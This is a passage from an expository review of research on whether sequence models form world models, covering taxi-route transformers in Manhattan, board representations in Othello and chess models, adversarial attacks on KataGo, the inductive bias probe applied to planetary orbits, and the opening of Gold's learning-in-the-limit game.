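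But the navigator would get a perfect score on compression, because she gives the same advice to any two cars at the same corner with the same destination, however they got there. The objection could account for much of the shortest-path model's low scores on distinction, 0.35 and 0.20, but it doesn't explain the 0.10 on compression. The model still fails 30% of its compression tests when the cutoff is lowered to one in a million, which should readmit many merely bad turns.

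Detours answer the objection more directly, because they involve no cutoff. The researchers make the bad turn for the model, which then has to find a valid way to the destination. A preference for good turns would help it do this, but would not explain why its most likely next turn is onto a street that doesn't exist, or why it ends the trip in the wrong place.

The map reconstruction also avoids most of the problem. If the model never uses a legal street, that street is missing from the map. The algorithm adds a nonexistent street only when the model produces an invalid turn. Because the researchers sampled routes according to the model's probabilities, some invalid turns could be very unlikely draws, but these are uncommon. Beckmann and colleagues examined 1,681 invalid turns by the random-walk model and found that it had given invalid turns a total probability below 0.1% in only 6% of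 cases.

In the random-walk model's training data, hardly any turn is bad unless it leaves too few moves to reach the destination. The model's distinction scores are nearly perfect, as expected if the objection is right, but it still fails half of its compression tests.

These tests cannot show whether the shortest-path model has a wrong map of the places off its usual routes or no map of them at all. Either way, a driver who has missed a turn can't rely on its directions.

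### A good map that the model cannot always read

The map reconstructed from the random-walk model is full of impossible streets, yet the model still handles a detour on every second move. This is puzzling, because if the model represented Manhattan as badly as the map does, it should fail much sooner.

Beckmann and colleagues looked for a map inside the same trained model. For each intersection, they averaged the network's internal activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which left a pattern characteristic of that intersection. They could then tell where the car was by finding the pattern closest to the network's current activity. For 99.6% of intersections, this method was correct on at least nine visits out of ten.

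The researchers then tested whether the model uses these patterns. They brought the car to an intersection one move from its destination, removed that intersection's pattern, and added the pattern of another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the move that would have been right from the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8% of trials when they added the pattern of a random intersection.

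The model also encodes how the streets connect. For each compass direction, the researchers trained a probe to predict, from the model's activity, the intersection that a move would reach. The probes were right 89.2% of the time at intersections they had not seen in training, even for moves the car did not make. A separate part of that activity encodes the direction to the destination. When the researchers removed it, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of the longest trips that reached the destination fell from 94% to 23%.

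According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model makes mistakes because it loses track of the car's position. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections share a small part of the network's activity, so they overlap. If the pattern for the car's true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can replace it, and the model proposes a turn that would be legal there. This often does no harm, since intersections with the same exits tend to have similar patterns, and the model can usually recover the car's position from the preceding moves.

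The harmful cases are concentrated in situations that are rare in training. In random walks, a car is seldom 20 moves from its destination after making 60 moves. Such states make up 0.1% of states in ordinary test routes and 5.4% in routes between random pairs, where they account for 57% of the times the model left the streets. Repeated detours also lead to such states, because they keep pushing the car away from its destination. The random-walk model's training data therefore has a gap too, although a much smaller one than the shortest-path model's.

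To test this explanation, the researchers strengthened the pattern for the true position after every move:

| Test of the random-walk model | Without help | With the true position strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Routes between random pairs that stay on real streets | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Valid routes with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression precision | 0.52 | 0.69 |

(Vafa and colleagues had reported 0.51 for the same detours, from a smaller sample.)

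The correction prevented about two thirds of the departures from the streets, but only about a quarter of the failures with detours and a third of those on compression. It acted on a single layer, so a more thorough correction might do better. So far, the evidence that the model leaves the streets because it loses track of its location is stronger than the evidence that this explains all of its trouble with detours.

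Beckmann and colleagues also question what the compression score measures. They inspected 146 pairs of prefixes, of which 94 failed the test. In every pair, the model's activity after both prefixes indicated the correct shared intersection. The errors arose later, on the way to the destination. When the researchers changed only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. A low score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has mistaken one place for two, but it still indicates a fault, because a model that used its map reliably would pass at any distance.

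This improves the case for only the random-walk model. In the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections, and the patterns gave the correct set of legal turns for 18.1%, compared with 9.6% for always guessing the most common set. The model's compass is nearly as accurate as the random-walk model's, but it appears not to have much of a map. That would fit a model that gives excellent routes until something forces it off them.

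These figures don't necessarily contradict the score of 0.91 that Vafa and colleagues got with their probe, because the two methods measure different things. In a separate comparison on the shortest-path model, Beckmann and colleagues found that a trained probe identified the position 92.3% of the time, against 53.9% for the averaged patterns. But when they edited the model's activity to move the car, using the probe's version of the position changed the next turn less often than using the averaged patterns (20.5% against 35.5%), so the probe was worse at finding the information the model uses. The shortest-path model might still encode a map in some form that neither method detects.

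Whether the random-walk model has a map of Manhattan thus depends on the definition. Vafa and colleagues require a model to produce the right outputs after every prefix, which this one doesn't do. If a map only has to be an encoding of the streets that affects the next turn, the model has a good one.

### More training on the same streets

Teoh and colleagues found that one pass through the data was not enough for the random-walk model's performance to settle. They trained narrower transformers on the same random walks for six passes. One used ordinary next-token prediction, and another used their method, which also predicts the next internal state. The other two used MTP and JTP, which train a network to predict several tokens ahead.

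| Training on random walks | Compression precision | Valid routes with 75% random detours |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, one pass (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.50 | 74% |
| Next-token prediction, six passes | 0.65 | 85% |
| JTP, six passes | 0.32 | 87% |
| MTP, six passes | 0.64 | 95% |
| Predicting the next internal state, six passes | 0.71 | 95% |

Some of the fragility in the original experiment therefore came from short training. The reconstructed map also improved. With Teoh and colleagues' method, the false streets were sparse and mostly local.

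The table gives another reason to be cautious about compression scores. The JTP model has the lowest score of the five but handles detours better than either model trained on next tokens alone. The MTP model has about the same compression score as the six-pass next-token model but fails on a third as many trips. A high score can also be misleading, because a model's continuations can be consistent and still wrong. Early in a training run that Beckmann and colleagues followed, a model scored 0.40 on compression when only 1.8% of its routes between random pairs stayed on real streets. A developer who wants to know whether drivers can safely miss a turn would do better to test missed turns directly.

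## Predicting legal moves in Othello, chess and Go

The taxi models easily passed the next-token test and the probe for the current intersection. Both tests come from earlier work on board games, which suit this research because the rules are exact and the state is little more than the board and whose turn it is. The best-known experiment used Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and all the trapped discs change colour. A list of the moves therefore gives the position of every disc, but finding the colours requires working out the captures.

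Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists. It never received a board or the rules, and each of the 60 squares where a player can move was just a token. One version learned from about 112,000 championship games, and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the championship model's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the random-game model's 0.01%. Memorized games can't explain the low error rates, because a model trained on random games that left out one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

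### Reading and editing the board

The researchers then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. On the random-game model, linear probes were wrong about at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer, which can do more computing of their own, were wrong about as few as 1.7%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a probe might work out the board by itself. But the same kind of probe was wrong about more than 25% of squares when it read the activity of an untrained network, so the trained model seems to do most of the computing needed to work out the board.

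Editing the board provides stronger evidence. Li, Hopkins and colleagues adjusted the model's activity until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's top eight predictions and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average number of these errors from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can reach, so the model wasn't simply recalling positions from its training data.

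Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler encoding in the same random-game model, which represents discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. A disc is black if it is mine on Black's turn or yours on White's turn. A linear probe can't compute this either-or condition, which would explain why the earlier linear probes did badly. With the new labels, linear probes read up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Editing also became simpler. To change a disc from yours to mine, the researchers added the "mine" direction for that square to the activity at every layer, which left only 0.10 errors on average.

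*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these probes with a baseline that ignores captures and leaves every disc in its original colour. The linear probe for black and white does worse than this baseline, so its accuracy is not evidence that the model tracks captures. The linear probe for mine and yours recovers 92% of what the baseline misses.

Other researchers have since found similar encodings in other models. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, learned very similar features of the board. In *MetaOthello* (2026), editing the encoded board also changed the predictions of models trained on more than one version of Othello's rules. A probe for one version worked almost as well for editing boards from another.

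A model can represent the board accurately without having a general rule for captures. A person could work out each disc's colour by replaying the game one move at a time, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, too few to process up to 60 moves in sequence. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an online analysis from 2024, argues that the model combines many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. One such rule might recognize captures only along the top edge. The analysis could not exclude the possibility that the model also uses a single compact algorithm. One reader replied that a collection of such rules may be close to the best that a network of this design can do. Still, a model that works this way could make mistakes in unusual positions that ordinary test games seldom reach.

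### Championship games and random games

Vafa and colleagues ran their compression, distinction and detour tests on the two original Othello models. The detours in this table are random legal moves:

| Othello model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal games, no detours | Legal games, 1% detours | Legal games, 10% detours | Legal games, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
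| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The results were similar with adversarial detours. The random-game model does better than its Manhattan counterpart, which failed half of its compression tests, but it still predicts an illegal move in about one position in 10,000.

The championship model's perfect score without detours is surprising, because about one in twenty of its predictions is illegal in other people's games. At that rate, hardly any 60-move game would be free of errors. When the model chooses every move itself, it probably stays with sequences it predicts well, and a detour takes it out of them. As with the taxi models, confusing bad moves with impossible ones might lower the distinction scores, but it wouldn't make the next move the model chooses illegal.

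We can't tell from the Othello results whether the random-game model learned the rules better because its games were random or because it had nearly 180 times as many of them. To find out, we need to compare models trained on similar numbers of expert and random games.

### Legal moves that provoke illegal ones

Balogh and Jelasity make this comparison in chess, using six training sets. Three contain random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contain, respectively, 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which the strong engine Stockfish played White, and 16 million games between people on the website Lichess. They trained four models on each set, 24 in all. Two of the four learned ordinary next-token prediction, and two learned to spread their probability evenly over the legal options. In each pair, they trained one model jointly with a linear board probe.

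In the main test, each game starts with ten moves from the model's training data. An adversary then plays White and always moves legally, while the model plays Black and always chooses its most likely move. The adversary succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or ends the game when the rules don't. In a harder version, the game starts with random legal moves that are not in the training data. The table shows how often five adversaries succeeded against the ordinary next-token model trained on Lichess games:

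| How the adversary chooses among its legal moves | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes some illegal reply as likely as possible | 39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |
| Makes the probe misread the board as badly as possible | 6% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Takes the move the model considers least likely | 7% | 17% | 27% | 37% |
| Takes the move the model considers most likely | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |
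| Moves at random | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |

This model looks much better in ordinary test games, where 99.85% of its moves are legal. None of the 24 models is sound, and against most of them at least one adversary succeeded in nearly every game. The researchers repeated the study with another 24 models, built on the LLaMA architecture, and found them even less reliable.

The adversary that looks for illegal replies is the strongest of the five against every model. It checks each of its legal moves and plays the one after which the model would give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. The adversary that picks the least likely move, which Vafa and colleagues used for their adversarial detours, usually does about as well as random play. An unusual position isn't necessarily one where the model is prone to error, so a model can keep producing legal moves through such detours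 and still have serious gaps.

When Balogh and Jelasity changed the strongest adversary to maximize the total probability of all illegal replies, it succeeded in 48% of games from familiar openings, so the 39% is not an upper limit. An adversarial test has an advantage over a score with a cutoff because a single illegal reply disproves soundness without anyone having to choose a threshold, but a failed attack proves very little.

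Some of the failures were games the model ended too early, which is less serious than playing an illegal move. About 70% of the Lichess games end before checkmate or a draw under the rules, usually because somebody resigns, and the model seems to have learned to stop early too. When White played the moves the model ranked highest, most of the failures were premature endings. The study counts these as rule violations, but a person watching might take them for resignations. Against the strongest adversary, however, most of the model's failures were illegal moves.

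### Why random games helped less in chess

In Manhattan and Othello, the models trained on random sequences were much more robust. The chess results from familiar openings showed the opposite. The stronger version of the attack succeeded in 99% of games against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, but in only 64% against the one trained on 8 million Stockfish games. The amount of data can't explain this difference, because the less robust model was trained on more games.

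Part of the explanation is that the attack tests only the model's top choice. A model trained on random games learns to give all legal moves similar probabilities, so a small error can make an illegal move the top choice. A model trained on strong games concentrates its probability on a few good moves, so it would take a larger error for an illegal move to overtake them.

Balogh and Jelasity also suspect that such a model's good moves keep the game close to games it saw in training. The results support this, as the Lichess model became much easier to attack after random openings, which took the game far from its training data without changing the rules.

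Game length probably matters too. Against an opponent who moved at random, games with the Lichess model lasted about 50 moves after the opening, compared with about 107 for the largest random-game model. The Lichess model presumably won many games quickly, which gave it fewer chances to make an illegal move. This would also explain why it failed more often against an opponent that played the model's own top-ranked moves than against a random one, since games against a competent opponent last longer. Othello games have at most 60 moves, so this advantage can't be nearly as large there.

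The success rates also combine different errors. In its original form, the strongest adversary succeeded in 97% of games against the largest random-game model, but it forced an illegal move in only 45%. In most of its other successes, the model ended the game too soon. The gap between this model and the Lichess model is much smaller if we count only illegal moves, although we can't know what would have happened if the games had continued.

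Random games are still better training data if the aim is to learn every legal move. Balogh and Jelasity compared the legal moves in each position with the moves to which a model gave at least 1% probability, and the two sets matched more closely for models trained on random games. Some of that difference must arise because models trained on strong games give little probability to moves that are legal but bad. A model can therefore make fewer illegal moves in ordinary play while having a less complete picture of what is legal.

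Spreading the probability evenly over the legal moves is meant to let a model train on good games without learning to ignore bad moves. Against random play, the Lichess model trained this way lasted about 132 moves after the opening. It still failed in 91% of games, typically because models trained this way became extremely unreliable after move 150. The researchers had removed all longer games from the training data. A bishop moves the same way at move 151 as at move 149, so a model that relied only on the board and the rules would not break down there. The LLaMA models could make legal moves beyond this limit, perhaps because they represent places in a sequence differently, but they were still strongly biased towards the same length.

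### Does the board drive the move?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual account of Othello-GPT, in which the model first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their chess models, the board a probe reads plays no causal role in predicting the next token. One of their four reasons is that the models often made illegal moves that the probe's board would have ruled out.

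Their adversary that targets the probe makes the probe misread the board, but this seldom leads to illegal moves. Training a probe together with the model also has little effect on soundness. For the Lichess next-token model, it made the probe almost perfect but lowered the strongest adversary's success rate only from 39% to 35% of games. The researchers also computed the direction in which the activity in the model's last layer would have to change to improve the move prediction, and the direction that would improve the probe's reading. The two were almost at right angles in all 24 models, so a small change that improved the move prediction would barely affect the probe's reading, and vice versa.

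This seems to contradict the Othello experiments, in which editing the model's board changed the moves it predicted. The difference between games doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) cites work in which editing a chess model's board also shifted its move probabilities. But the two groups ran different experiments, so their results may be compatible.

The chess probes read only the last layer, which feeds directly into the prediction of the next token. The model could have used its board in earlier layers and kept a copy that no longer affects the prediction. In Othello-GPT, the nonlinear probe's error rate rises from 1.7% in the seventh layer to 4.6% in the eighth, which suggests that the board is already fading by then. The successful Othello edits changed several layers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg explain that some of a transformer's layers are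 still building up the board while others are already using it, so reading the board from one layer is easier than controlling it there.

The chess probes may also have found the wrong representation of the board. They labelled pieces as white or black, whereas Othello-GPT tracks whether a piece belongs to the current player or the opponent. Colour is easier to track in chess because pieces never change sides, and these probes were about as accurate as earlier ones that used relative labels. But a more accurate probe doesn't necessarily lead to more effective edits. When Beckmann and colleagues edited the car's position in the shortest-path taxi model, edits based on a trained probe changed the next turn less often than edits based on averaged patterns, although the probe identified the position far more accurately.

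An illegal move from a correct board is also limited evidence that a model isn't using the board, because the model may use it but know the rules imperfectly. Trying to move a piece from an empty square would suggest that the model had the wrong board, but the most common errors included moving a blocked piece, failing to deal with a check, jumping over pieces and castling illegally. A beginner can make all of these mistakes while looking at the board.

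Othello-GPT shows how a model can use its internal board without depending on it entirely. From about the middle of the game, it often settles on the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the complete board appears. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has simpler shortcuts for the endgame, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board still works at that stage, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. If the chess models also combine a board with shortcuts, an adversary could find positions where a shortcut overrides the board and gives the wrong answer, even though the board matters in most positions.

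The Othello edits are better evidence on causation, because researchers changed the model's internal board directly and observed the result, while the chess attacks are better evidence on reliability, because they search for positions where a model fails instead of averaging over ordinary ones. Researchers could settle the dispute directly by editing the internal boards of Balogh and Jelasity's models across several layers, both in ordinary positions and just before an illegal move. If the edits worked in ordinary positions but not just before illegal moves, both groups would be largely right.

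### Go programs and rings of stones

Superhuman Go programs have the rules built in, so they don't make illegal moves, but they can still be badly wrong about a position. A player captures a group of stones in Go by surrounding it, and these programs misjudge the safety of groups that form a ring. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary that exploits this weakness and beats KataGo, a leading program, even when KataGo uses ten million search steps per move. One of the researchers learned the method and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo's developers then added examples of the attack to its training, but a new version of the attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 program, according to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The developers trained on that version too, but another one won 56% of games against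 the May 2024 program, even when KataGo used a long search. The extra training had helped, since these win rates were lower than the original attack's, but the new ring-shaped groups were still easy for a person to handle correctly.

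## Predicting planetary orbits without the law of gravity

The taxi and board-game tests evaluate a model on its original task. But people often fine-tune a trained model for a new task, which means training it further on a small number of new examples. For instance, someone might fine-tune a route-finder to estimate walking times. If the model has a good map, a few examples should be enough, because it only has to learn how walking time depends on places it already represents.

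*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) builds a test on this idea, with planetary motion as its main example. A foundation model is one trained on a large dataset so that people can adapt it to many tasks. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from geometric patterns, such as their elliptical orbits. Isaac Newton's law of gravity later explained those patterns and also solved problems unrelated to predicting orbits. The researchers trained a network that predicts orbits very accurately, then tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's law.

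### The inductive bias probe

A model's inductive bias is the way it extends a small amount of new data to cases it has not seen. To measure it, the researchers choose a candidate world model, which consists of a set of states and a function φ that gives the state for each input. They create many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state, and fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each. Then they compare the copies' outputs on new inputs. Many functions of the state can fit a small dataset, so there is no single correct answer. The test is whether the copies extend the data according to the state. (Despite its name, the inductive bias probe doesn't read a model's internal activity.)

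For a finite number of states and outputs of 0 or 1, the probe gives two scores. Let m̂_D be the copy fine-tuned on dataset D, and let 1(…) equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise:

R-IB = E[1(m̂_D(Xᵢ) = m̂_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) = φ(Xⱼ)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m̂_D(Xᵢ) = m̂_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) ≠ φ(Xⱼ)]

R-IB is how often two inputs with the same state get the same output, and D-IB is how often two inputs with different states get different outputs. They resemble the compression and distinction scores from the taxi study, but they measure what a model does after learning something new.

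One of the paper's test worlds is a row of positions. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares it to a frog jumping between lily pads. Suppose there are four pads and the frog starts on pad 1. Each dataset labels pad 2 and pad 3 with a 0 or a 1, and has one training example for each pad. The training examples are right-left-right, which ends on pad 2, and right-right-right-left, which ends on pad 3. The new inputs are A (right) and B (right-right-left), which end on pad 2, and C (right-right), which ends on pad 3.

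A model that uses the frog's position gives A and B the label of pad 2, and C the label of pad 3. A model that looks only at the last move fits both training examples just as well. But it gives A and C the label of pad 2, because they end in "right", and B the label of pad 3:

| Label of pad 2 | Label of pad 3 | Outputs for A, B, C using position | Outputs for A, B, C using the last move |
|---|---|---|---|
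| 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

For A and B, the position model has an R-IB of 1 and the last-move model has 1/2, which is no better than guessing. For A and C, the position model has a D-IB of 1/2 and the last-move model has 0. The position model can't do better than 1/2 because random labels match half the time. The researchers therefore rescale both scores to run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

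When outputs are continuous, as with forces, the probe measures how well the output for one input predicts the output for another across all the datasets:

Î(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m̂_D(xᵢ)), m̂_D(xⱼ))]

Here ℓ measures error, and the function h predicts one output from the other. In the orbit experiment, h leaves the output unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference, so Î is close to zero when the two outputs are similar in every dataset. The researchers calculate the same quantity for an "oracle" that receives the true state. If the model extends data as the oracle does, the two quantities match for every pair of inputs.

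### Accurate orbits, strange forces

The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. Each training sequence lists the positions of these bodies at intervals of a week or six months, with every coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. On new solar systems, the network's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. Its mean squared error 100 steps ahead was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

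In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output was a linear function of the state. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet. Newton's law gives the size of this force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. On the orbits of our solar system, with 1% of the true forces as training examples, the network predicted both the size and direction of the force poorly.

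For a larger test, the researchers used 10,000 solar systems and predicted only the size of the force. They applied symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits the predictions, to five random samples. They call each sample a galaxy:

| Sample | Formula for the predicted force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
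| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of these formulas don't include the distance. The researchers also gave the true states to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar training examples. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

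The table is good evidence that the transformer's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the transformer uses several other laws. Vafa and colleagues conclude that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But according to the paper's appendix, one fine-tuned model made all the predictions, and if no short formula fits them, symbolic regression may well return a different bad formula for each sample.

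The size of the force is also hard to predict from an orbit, because a planet's mass cancels out of its own motion. Gravity pulls twice as hard on a planet with twice the mass, but that planet is also twice as hard to accelerate. Its orbit around a much heavier star therefore reveals almost nothing about its mass, and even someone who knows the law of gravity couldn't calculate the force from the orbit alone.

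The researchers partly dealt with this by including two labelled points from every test system in the training data, which is enough to work out the missing constant. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal both masses. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave F ∝ m₁/e^r, which falls with distance but still isn't Newton's law. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The predictions were still poor, so the choice of target can't explain the whole failure.

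### Lily pads, Othello and language models

The researchers also tested five types of network on rows of two to five lily pads and on Othello. After training, the networks' top predictions were always valid on five pads and legal at least 99.2% of the time in Othello. On the lily pads, the inductive bias scores were high when there were few pads but fell as more were added, and the transformer did worst.

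For Othello, the table compares networks trained on game records with untrained networks of the same type. The last column shows how accurately they could say which colour had more discs after fine-tuning on that task:

| Network | R-IB, untrained → trained | D-IB, untrained → trained | Accuracy on majority colour, untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 76% → 79% |
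| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 79% → 90% |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75% → 96% |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 82% → 94% |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82% → 97% |

Training on Othello games clearly helped the transformer answer a new question about the board, although neither of its inductive bias scores improved, so it is hard to treat a low score as proof that nothing transfers.

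Vafa and colleagues argue that networks with better scores transfer better. They combine the scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and report correlations of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96 with accuracy on three questions about the board, but omit the signs. Recalculating the correlations from the published tables gives −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so networks with higher combined scores tended to do worse. The correlations stay negative even without the untrained RNN, which has by far the highest combined score.

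The paper explains more convincingly what the Othello networks use instead of the board. Different boards can allow the same legal moves, and the networks distinguished such boards less well than boards with different legal moves (for the transformer, a D-IB of 0.46 against 0.63). When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the predicted boards often had discs of the wrong colour but allowed exactly the right legal moves. Discs that don't affect the next move can still matter later, so a network must be able to work out their colours when they do. But training it to predict the next move doesn't make it use that information in a new task.

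The July 2025 version of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also reports a much smaller test of three large language models released in 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave each model a planet's position at 450 points in time and the size of the force at ten of those points. They asked for the remaining values without saying that these were forces. Symbolic regression on the answers gave F ∝ m₁ for o3 and Gemini, and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. This is weak evidence about whether language models can apply Newton's law, because the test had only five solar systems and also required the models to recognize unlabelled numbers as forces. In some of those systems the force hardly changed, so a formula could fit well without including distance.

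### Does fine-tuning erase the physics?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the model in the orbit experiment may have represented forces well at first and lost them during fine-tuning. They left a trained network unchanged and used a linear probe to read physical quantities from its activity, including in simulations with conditions outside its training data. They report correlations above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 where fine-tuning had destroyed the structure. When they repeated the orbit experiment, fine-tuning made the network's deeper layers discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, in favour of constants such as mass.

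That would explain why so many of the formulas omit distance. But fine-tuning isn't always so destructive. In one of Internò and colleagues' gas simulations, a fully fine-tuned network predicted energy almost as well as the probe did (a correlation of 0.81 against 0.83). In a simulated supernova, fine-tuning was misleading in the opposite direction, because it gave accurate answers even though the original network had failed to learn the dynamics.

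The Othello results also depend on the amount of fine-tuning data. When the number of examples per dataset increased from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB score fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB score rose from 0.36 to 0.85. An inductive bias score therefore describes a model together with how it was fine-tuned.

Finding the force with a linear probe doesn't show that the network uses it. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained networks to predict one-dimensional views of two moving discs. Probes could read the discs' positions from the networks' activity, but editing the activity along the probes' directions to move a disc didn't produce the right next view. Another method, which learned to convert positions directly into internal activity, succeeded. So the failure of one editing method doesn't prove that a network lacks usable information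 about the state.

The forces come out wrong whether the original network never learned the physics or lost it during fine-tuning, so the difference matters little to someone who plans to fine-tune a model. It matters more to a developer who wants to fix the problem. If the original network learned the physics, adapting it more gently might be enough, but otherwise the original training has to change.

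Some evidence suggests that the original training matters. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on similar orbit data and gave some of them the extra objective of predicting how their internal representation of a planet would change as the planet moved. This objective used no information about forces or masses. They then fine-tuned all the models in the same way, with 25 force labels per orbit. In some comparisons, the extra objective improved the force predictions, and the improvement in predicted direction carried over to orbits with a different shape or star mass. If fine-tuning alone caused the errors in the force predictions, changing the earlier training should have made no difference.

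### Models that compute forces

Researchers have recovered Newton's law of gravity from networks with more physics built in. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lemos and others, who recovered it from a graph neural network that they built around Newton's laws of motion and trained on orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, wanted to find out how little a transformer needs. They first found a fault in how the original network represents position. Coordinates are rounded into tokens, and before training, the tokens for neighbouring positions are no more related than any other two. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token representations with an R² of only about 0.86. Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker", since gravity depends on distance. That seems too strong, because later layers could correct the positions,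 and the network's predictions are far more accurate than its token representations.

They then trained transformers on exact coordinates. At first, small errors built up until a predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the predictions much more stable, but didn't by itself lead to Newton's law. What mattered was how many past positions the transformer could see:

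| Past positions available | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A short calculation shows why two positions lead to forces. For a small time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line. The last term adds the acceleration a(t), which is the gravitational force divided by the planet's mass. A transformer given only two positions has to compute this term from the planet's current position. With 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it.

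This is the clearest case of an ordinary transformer learning to represent gravitational force, but the setting is simpler than the original. Every orbit has the same time step and a star of the same mass, so the model never has to learn how force depends on the star's mass. The researchers also had to know that two positions were enough. Because they measured force with linear probes, we don't know whether the model would do better than the original when fine-tuned on a new task.

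The ellipse model correctly describes the orbits in its data, since a planet with a single star follows an ellipse. A low score on a test for Newtonian mechanics may therefore mean that a model has learned another accurate description of the same data. That description might stop working if a second star entered the system, because the orbits would no longer be ellipses. On ordinary orbits, however, the ellipse model, which had the longer memory, predicted more accurately than the model that computed forces, so a developer who compared only their prediction errors would choose the ellipse model.

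## A learner that generates correctly without knowing which world it is in

In the orbit experiment, different training might have led the network to the right law. But there are worlds that no learner can identify from examples alone. In some of these worlds, a learner can still produce correct outputs forever.

The learning theorist Mark Gold described the problem in 1967 as a game between an adversary and a learner. A "language" in this game is any set of strings, such as all the valid trips in a town. Both players know a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidate languages. The adversary secretly picks one and lists its strings one at a time, in any order and with repeats allowed, but every string must appear eventually. After each string, the learner guesses which candidate the adversary picked. It never sees an invalid string, and nobody tells it whether its guess is right. The learner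 identifies the language "in the limit" if every guess is right from some point on.

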